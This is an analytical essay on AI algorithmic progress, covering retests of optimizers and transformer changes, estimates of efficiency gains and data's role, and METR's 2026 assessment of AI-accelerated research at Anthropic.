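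Ships stopped growing because of costs and a lack of demand, neither of which the curve reflected. A similar curve for AI would be suspect for the same reason, although the limits on AI would more likely be chips and electricity than a lack of customers.

Computing is a closer comparison, because engineers use computers to design better computers. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improved at an increasing rate over long spans, though steady exponential growth is a reasonable approximation over fifty years or less. So better computers may have sped up later improvements somewhat, but never enough to cause runaway progress, and the industry still needed many more researchers.

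AI may be able to replace the researchers who improve it, which chips never could. Grace wrote in 2013 that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. But she warned that past rates would be a weak guide once AI reached human level, because AI systems doing research could be more productive than people and would attract more investment. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research staff 18-fold. A company whose AI could do the same work as its research staff could match that increase as soon as it had the computing power to run the extra copies.

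## How many new AI methods turn out to be real improvements

Researchers publish new AI methods much faster than companies replace the methods in their leading models. When other researchers retest the new methods under equal conditions, most bring little or no improvement. AI can progress quickly despite this high failure rate, because a few successes can outweigh hundreds of failures.

### What has changed since 2017

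Leading language models have changed in six main ways since 2017.

| Change | Date | What it does | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Processes a whole passage in parallel, with each word drawing on the others | New design built around attention, which researchers had used in translation since 2014 |
| Cheaper attention | 2019 onwards | Cuts the memory a model needs for long texts | New variants of the transformer's attention |
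| Mixture of experts | 2020 | Runs only a small part of a large model on each piece of text | Idea from 1991 |
| Revised balance of model size and data | 2022 | Trains a smaller model on more text for the same budget | Correction of advice from 2020 |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | Steers a model towards answers that people prefer | Reinforcement learning, which is decades old |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | Rewards a model for reaching correct answers through long chains of reasoning | Reinforcement learning again |

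The transformer and the more efficient forms of attention were new designs. The original transformer could in principle handle text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit it needed so much memory that the chips sat mostly idle. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2019 variant solved the memory problem but made models perform worse, and later variants recovered most of the loss.

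Mixture of experts and reinforcement learning are old ideas that became more useful as models grew. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained one that has 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 8 billion at a time. This matters most when running the whole model would be too expensive. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needs a model that can already solve some of the problems, since otherwise there are no correct answers to reward.

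In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models rather than more text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that this was a mistake, and that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. The mistake may have lasted two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

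Companies have also adopted smaller changes, such as new activation functions, which are simple operations inside each layer. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look very different as algorithms, though they were released almost six years apart. The algorithms in leading models have therefore changed more slowly than the number of new papers suggests.

### Old methods that caught up after tuning

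Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. A new method can look better than an old one just because its inventors chose its settings more carefully than the old one's.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested whether newer designs were better than the LSTM, which dates from 1997. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a standard collection of text, a large LSTM had scored 78.4 in 2014, and two newer designs had since reached 65.4 and 62.4. When an automated tuner was used to search for the best settings for each design, an LSTM with 24 million parameters reached 58.3, while the newer designs reached 62.2 and 59.7.

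Language models had still improved a great deal in those three years, but the gains came from better settings and a few simple additions, not from replacing the LSTM. For example, using the same parameters to represent words at the network's input and output improved results by about six points. The transformer, which appeared a month before the retest, later replaced all three designs.

New methods brought smaller gains in metric learning, which trains a system to place similar images close together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 training objectives published between 2006 and 2019 in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. When all the methods were tuned equally, the contrastive loss scored 68.1% on bird photographs, level with the best newer methods. On photographs of cars and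 of products, the best newer methods were three or four percentage points ahead.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They used a model with 223 million parameters, kept either its size or its computation roughly constant where they could, and compared results on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

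A change might have failed because the team had implemented it wrongly or chosen bad settings. Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementation was correct. The team also tried 25 combinations of settings for one method, the Universal Transformer. None matched the ordinary transformer, even though the Universal Transformer normally used about four times as much computation.

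### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Recent retests have focused on optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW, the standard for nearly a decade, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, an alternative introduced in 2024, treats a layer's parameters as a table and evens out the adjustment so that no single pattern of change dominates.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists eight optimizers that their inventors claimed train models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimizer separately. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by how much text a model needed to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

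In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the larger models had the wrong settings. The best learning rate changes as a model grows, and tuning a large model directly is too expensive, so researchers have to predict the rate. With better prediction rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but with the wrong rules their advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.

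A follow-up paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026), recovered some of the lost speed by holding the overall size of each table of parameters constant during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's advantage from about 10% to between 20 and 30%. The first retest had shown that the original claims were too high, but it also identified a problem that researchers could fix.

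The best optimizer also depends on the conditions. Khona and colleagues found that two new optimizers, Muon and SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP also kept working well when each training step used up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Using more tokens per step helps companies spread training over many chips.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, on very small language models. Models trained with Muon learned more from the same data, but those trained with AdamW were ahead after equal training time. Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of its training time. The researchers warn that this result may not hold for larger models or better-optimised software.

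The broadest recent test of changes to the transformer is less encouraging. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. But testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5% significance threshold gives a 62% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. Under a stricter threshold that allows for this, only two of the six improvements remained. With one of those two, training broke down on all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

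The full results are less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Seven models, each with a promising change, completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. These gains are several times the normal variation between runs of the smaller model. However, three of the seven changes share an ingredient. Zhao and colleagues also trained the larger unmodified model only once, so a single unlucky run could have made all seven changes look better.

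They also used the same settings for every method, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Two of the changes that did badly had produced gains in much larger models, and they tested one of these without part of its original design. The test therefore shows that most of these changes aren't easy improvements for a small model, but they may still be useful to a company training a much larger one.

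### Why so many improvements disappear

A weak baseline is often enough to make a new method look like an improvement. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that several optimizer papers had used for comparison, and a model with about 100 million parameters trained twice as fast. A new optimizer compared with the original recipe could therefore seem to double training speed even if it was no better than well-tuned AdamW.

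Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. In metric learning, some of the low scores for older methods seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available image comparisons and set one value about ten times too high. Musgrave and colleagues found that most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the older methods properly. A widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger image network than its competitors did. Before any metric learning, its network scored 48.7% on the bird photographs, and theirs scored 41.1%.

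Small differences in loss can make these problems much worse when researchers convert them into speed. In language modelling, loss falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly as:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss is then worth about 2% ÷ 0.05 = 40% of the compute. Slightly worse settings for the old method could therefore make the new one appear to give a 40% gain.

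Most researchers can afford to test only small models. Zhao and colleagues needed eight chips for about 16 hours for each run at 1.2 billion parameters, and 16 chips for about three days for each run at 3 billion. Leading models are far larger, so some gains measured in small models won't carry over to them, and a method that works only at large scale may never get past the first test.

Academic research also rewards novelty. Researchers can publish a new method that beats the old one, but they usually can't publish the finding that careful tuning makes the old one just as good. So they have good reason to spend most of their effort on their own method. If they publish only the experiments that work, some of the published gains will be luck. This can happen without dishonesty, and it gets worse as more people test more ideas.

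### What companies keep

AI companies can make fast progress even if most published methods don't work. Suppose a company tests 100 changes in a year and only five succeed, each making its models 1.2 times as compute-efficient, a gain Amodei describes as common. If the gains compound, its models become 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times as efficient. That is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

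One very large success can matter even more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the revised balance between model size and training data.

Controlled tests can also identify methods that last. The few changes that helped in the 2021 retest included SwiGLU (an activation function), RMSNorm (a simpler way to keep values inside the network stable) and mixture of experts. Many leading open models now use all three. Narang and colleagues had been cautious about mixture of experts because its inventors had developed it in the same software that the retest used, but it has since worked well in many other systems.

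Muon is a more recent example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that several Chinese developers have used it to train leading models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. The independent retests didn't reproduce the claimed doubling of training speed, but even a 10% saving is valuable on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

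Leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, so retests of published work may understate how often these companies' ideas succeed. Companies have a strong incentive to reject bad methods, because using one in a large training run would waste a lot of money. But outsiders can't check how well the secret methods work, and company researchers can also compare a favourite idea with a weak baseline. Secrecy doesn't always protect a lead for long. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, using less training compute.

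### Turnover without progress, and progress without turnover

Counting new methods can overstate or understate progress. In metric learning, researchers kept replacing the best published method for more than a decade, but accuracy under fair conditions rose only a little. The eight optimizers that supposedly doubled training speed were mostly rival replacements for AdamW, so their claimed gains can't all be multiplied together. Language models have been built on the transformer since 2017, and in that time they have gone from writing short passages to proving famous theorems. Much of that improvement came from more compute and better data, which a count of new methods would miss.

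A high turnover of published methods mainly shows that many people are working on a problem and that new ideas are easy to try. Adoption of the same method by several competing companies for their most expensive training runs, as some have done with Muon, is better evidence of progress. Even then, adoption shows only that the companies expect a gain, which could be 10% or tenfold.

Turnover will become an even worse measure if AI agents start inventing many methods. They could produce a hundred times as many apparent improvements as people do now, but if most came from weak baselines and lucky runs, the leading models might improve no faster than before.

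## Where the measured efficiency gains come from

Algorithmic progress should be a better guide than turnover, because it doesn't count new methods that bring no gain. But its rate and cause are both very uncertain. Much of the measured saving in training compute may come from better data, or from a few older ideas that bring larger gains as companies buy more chips.

### Lines and equations

The simpler way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fit a line through them. If the first model to reach some score used 10^24 FLOP, and a model released a year later used 2 × 10^23, the requirement fell fivefold in that year. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so many of these lines are fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI's Anson Ho mentions lines that imply gains of 30,000-fold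 a year, and even about 240 million-fold (5^12).

The measured gain also depends on how wasteful the first model was. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Many people believe that the developers of these two models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a developer uses ten times the compute it needs, and a rival matches its score a year later with methods three times as good as the best available before, the line shows a 30-fold gain even though the best methods improved only threefold.

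The other approach is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues used 231 models and began with a standard formula for pretraining loss:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let N and D count for more each year, as if a newer model had extra parameters and had been trained on extra text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if N and D each count for twice as much every 16 months, effective compute quadruples in that time. It therefore doubles every eight months, which is about the rate they found.

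This approach uses far more data, but it assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. The economist Parker Whitfill points out that this can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the methods' effect is attributed to compute, and the estimate is too low. If those companies have worse methods, as the commenter suggested about Grok 3, the estimate is too high. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the original estimate. If that refers to the exponential rate, 2.8-fold a year becomes about 12% a year.

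Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of their equation. In some of these, the benefit of extra compute could differ between designs or change over time. These versions explained 88 to 91% of the variation in new data, compared with about 91% for the version they chose. The same record therefore fits steady improvement at every scale almost as well as improvements that matter more in larger models.

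Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. It finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Unlike the 2024 equation, its method builds the scale without assuming how ability changes over time or with compute.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain |
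|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Equation fitted to pretraining results | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Statistical analysis of combined benchmark scores | About 6-fold |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Lines through equally able models | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | Judgement, counting all stages of training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

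Ho gives the last range as an 80% interval but suggests it is rough. Over six years, a twofold yearly gain compounds to 64-fold, and a 50-fold yearly gain compounds to about 16-billion-fold. Some of the uncertainty comes from reinforcement learning, since companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Companies also train models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

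Even the middle of Ho's range, a tenfold gain in efficiency per year, would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could account for a gain that large.

### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by replacing one part of a modern transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more training compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The transformer had only 3.6 million parameters.

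Most of the individual changes made little difference. The SwiGLU activation function improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position improved it by a factor of 1.44. Changing how the learning rate varies during training gave a gain of less than 5%. The largest gains, each just under twofold, came from the AdamW optimizer and from moving the step that keeps values inside the network stable.

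These savings also added up to less than expected. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older parts back into the transformer at once, it needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.43 times they got by multiplying the results for each part. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. So testing parts one at a time can make each improvement look more valuable than it was.

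Switching from an LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3, at a loss that the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Adding published estimates for methods not covered by the experiments brings the total gain for small models to about 20-fold. Hardware improved about 32-fold, so better algorithms contributed less than better chips at this scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and found that the rest fell with compute as follows:

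transformer: remaining loss ∝ compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining loss ∝ compute^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 19% of the transformer's remaining loss but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold by about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

If the lines remain straight as far as 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the study's figure for the compute frontier in 2025, the total gain over the LSTM reaches 21,400-fold. That gain is the product of three factors: 846 from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, nearly 10 from correcting the balance between model size and training text, and about 2.5 from everything else.

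That total is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so a small error in either slope changes it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10^16 FLOP, the estimated gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

LSTMs might also do better with different settings. Turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so they may still find better ways to train them.

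The experiments provide good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale in small models, but much weaker evidence about how large that advantage is in today's leading models.

### How an old idea can look like steady progress

Suppose a company discovers a design that halves the compute it needs when training with 10^20 FLOP, which is a compute multiplier of 2. The multiplier doubles each time training compute grows tenfold. The company then increases its training compute tenfold a year and makes no further discoveries.

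| Year | Training compute | Compute the old design would need | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 FLOP | 2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2 |
| 1 | 10^21 FLOP | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 |
| 2 | 10^22 FLOP | 8 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 |
| 3 | 10^23 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 16 |

Someone comparing the company's models with the old design would report that its algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. The saving is real, since the old design would need 16 times the compute to match the latest model. But the saving grew because the company bought more chips, and it would stop growing if the company stopped buying them.

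The apparent rate of improvement also depends on the reference design. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with steadily more compute. The efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so by that second measure their algorithms aren't improving.

A mistake can also waste more compute as scale increases. One example is the wrong balance of model size and training text, which researchers corrected in 2022. Fixing such a mistake shows up as a large efficiency gain, but developers can only fix it once.

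### Better data

Companies can also make a model more efficient by training it on better text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers trained early language models on messy web pages. They now filter that text heavily and add artificial examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge thinks that progress from 2022 to 2024 came largely from larger models and better data, but that algorithms have since begun to contribute more.

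In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han measured the gains from better training data and better model recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

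The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on pages from across the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

These gains overlap. Multiplying 12-fold by 3.7-fold gives about 44-fold, but improving the data and the recipe together raised efficiency only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced several parts of a transformer at once.

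Patel and Han's results may not apply to large models. A small model can't learn much, so each piece of text matters. A large model may do better with more text, even if much of it is poor. Better recipes may also matter more at scale, since some stop large training runs from breaking down. Both effects would make better data look more important in a small experiment than it is for a leading company.

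Better data seems to explain little of the measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. That leaves a factor of only 3.2 for data and everything else they left out. A commenter in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms* found the match between the two figures suspiciously close, and noted that the experiments seem to measure loss on ordinary pretraining text, where the benefits of better data may not show up.

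A model trained on carefully chosen textbooks might become much better at answering questions without getting better at predicting typical web pages. Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions, so both studies could be right.

### Distillation and cheaper copies

Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model BERT while using about 3% of its training compute. On a chart comparing the training compute of equally able models, this could look like an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed first.

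Companies can also use large models to write training data for their successors. But distillation doesn't fully explain the fast estimates. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

Even without distillation, a large saving can come from several modest ones. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes examines nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model about as capable as GPT-2 for around 600 times less money. Byrnes breaks that saving into four factors:

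6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

The largest single factor in the 600-fold saving is 8, and without it the saving would be 75-fold. The saving is measured in dollars rather than operations, so it includes gains from cheaper and faster chips as well as algorithmic progress.

### Anthropic's training figures

In December 2026, Anthropic published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

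Whether algorithms contribute more than compute depends partly on how fast compute has grown. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for the training compute of leading models. At that rate, algorithms supply about 42% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, if they improve 2.8-fold a year, and about 62% if they improve tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms supply 60 to 80% of overall AI progress. Kaplan's statement therefore fits the higher estimates better than the original estimate.

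A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP doesn't show how fast training compute grew beneath it. A company that went from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have used nine times the compute while staying under the ceiling. If compute barely grew while Claude kept improving, scale-dependent improvements would explain little of the recent progress, but the ceiling doesn't establish that. The statement also covers most of the models, not all of them. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of leading models, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

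Outside estimates of algorithmic progress may also need correcting, because Kaplan says the public has typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used. If researchers thought a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP when it took 10^26, they underestimated its efficiency by a factor of three. This changes the estimated rate of progress only if that factor grew or shrank over time, since overestimating every model's compute threefold would leave the yearly gain the same.

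Claude may not be typical either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has better data about its models than outsiders do, but it hasn't published enough for them to check how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

The statement also doesn't show that progress would continue without more chips. Companies use compute to test ideas as well as to train their final models, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen steeply. A company could keep its training runs the same size and still need many more experiments to find each improvement. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

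### What an experiment could settle

Three explanations are still plausible, and they can all be partly true. Companies may be finding many new methods that would help even if training compute stayed the same. They may be getting more out of a few older methods by training larger models. Or most of the gain may come from better data. Epoch AI's Ho thinks better data explains the past year's gains better than methods that work better at larger scale, because models improved without much growth in training compute.

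An AI company could separate out the effect of scale by training its newest recipe with last year's compute. Davidson (2026) proposes this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to correct estimates of whether AI progress could run away. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP and this year's with 10^26, and last year's recipe would have needed 10^27 to match the new model. By the usual calculation, algorithmic progress was tenfold.

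The company then trains the new recipe with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the result, the gain is still tenfold, and it didn't depend on larger training runs. If the old recipe would need only 2 × 10^25, the gain at fixed compute was twofold, and the other factor of five came from training at larger scale.

The company could measure the effect of data by repeating the smaller run with the new methods and last year's text. If a tenfold gain shrank to twofold, most of it would have depended on the new data. The company would need to tune each version separately and test the models on useful tasks as well as on loss. It should also report how much of the new data came from larger models, because the comparison could otherwise leave out the compute used to train them.

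Researchers could test Gundlach and colleagues' long extrapolation with less compute by training an LSTM with 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the operations in a run of 10^26 FLOP. According to the fitted lines, that LSTM should do only about as well as a transformer trained with 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a gap of nearly 200-fold. If the gap turned out to be only 30-fold, the transformer's growing advantage would explain much less of AI's past progress, and researchers would have to look for the missing gains in data and other methods.

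## Whether the pace of AI progress is rising

If AI were already doing much of the research at AI companies, their models should be improving faster than before. Two sets of figures from November 2026 suggest that they are. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026. But a single large jump can look like a faster trend for months, and it would be little help in predicting how fast AI will improve next year.

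### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

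The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup, which covers only well-specified tasks, is about 2 times, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

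The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Another possible reason is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is less reliable.

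METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of about 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers. Davidson notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the redactions include the details of the non-AI causes and METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

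Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its assessment more credible. Still, the evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster is much stronger than the public evidence about why they did.

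Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of this statement gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 based on one leading indicator.

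Whether the figure is slightly under or slightly over 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

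### One very good model

Suppose a company's score has been rising by 15 points a year. It then releases an unusually large model that scores 10 points above the trend, and afterwards progress continues at 15 points a year. Comparing the score just before the release with the score a year later gives a gain of 25 points, or 1.7 times the old rate, even though the trend was equally steep before and after the release.

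Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, could have caused a jump like this. It belonged to a new family of models above Opus, previously the company's largest. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it delivered roughly six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. It also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

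Todd, writing months before METR's report, thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. AI assistance seemed too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's researchers said Mythos made them four times as productive, but an outside estimate was closer to 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

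Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that the jump is temporary. If Anthropic increased its training compute faster than usual, its later models might return to a slower pace. The company might also have tuned Mythos more to the internal benchmarks in its index than to the ones outsiders use.

Later models suggest that a one-time jump doesn't fully explain the faster progress. Mowshowitz says the public models could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the trend, but Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Including the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

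Anthropic's progress could include both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, matched the data quite well. Assuming that Anthropic's researchers took ten weeks to start benefiting from Mythos raised the figure to 1.69. In these fits, the jump explains part of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, but most of the acceleration remains.

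Smaller models can make the new trend look steeper than it is. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may have distilled Mythos into better Opus models. If so, Opus would improve quickly until it caught up with Mythos.

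All these fits use only a few models with large margins of error, and dprkay accepts that the apparent change could be noise. Hiring might also explain some of it. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a leading cause, and a third favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

### The same speed-up, a year later

The ECI had sped up once before. In 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

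On this view, each company doubled its pace once, and the industry never reached four times the original rate. Anthropic's speed-up might be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. Few people credited AI assistance for faster progress in 2024, because coding agents weren't yet good enough to help much.

Growth in the length of task that models can complete sped up by a similar amount. According to dprkay, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in this length, so doubling the index's slope squares the yearly growth factor. That would raise the earlier rate of 3.3-fold a year to about 11-fold, close to the recent tenfold rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

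Results on one benchmark support the view that reinforcement learning caused the 2024 acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If their methods had been improving faster in general, progress on this benchmark would probably have sped up too.

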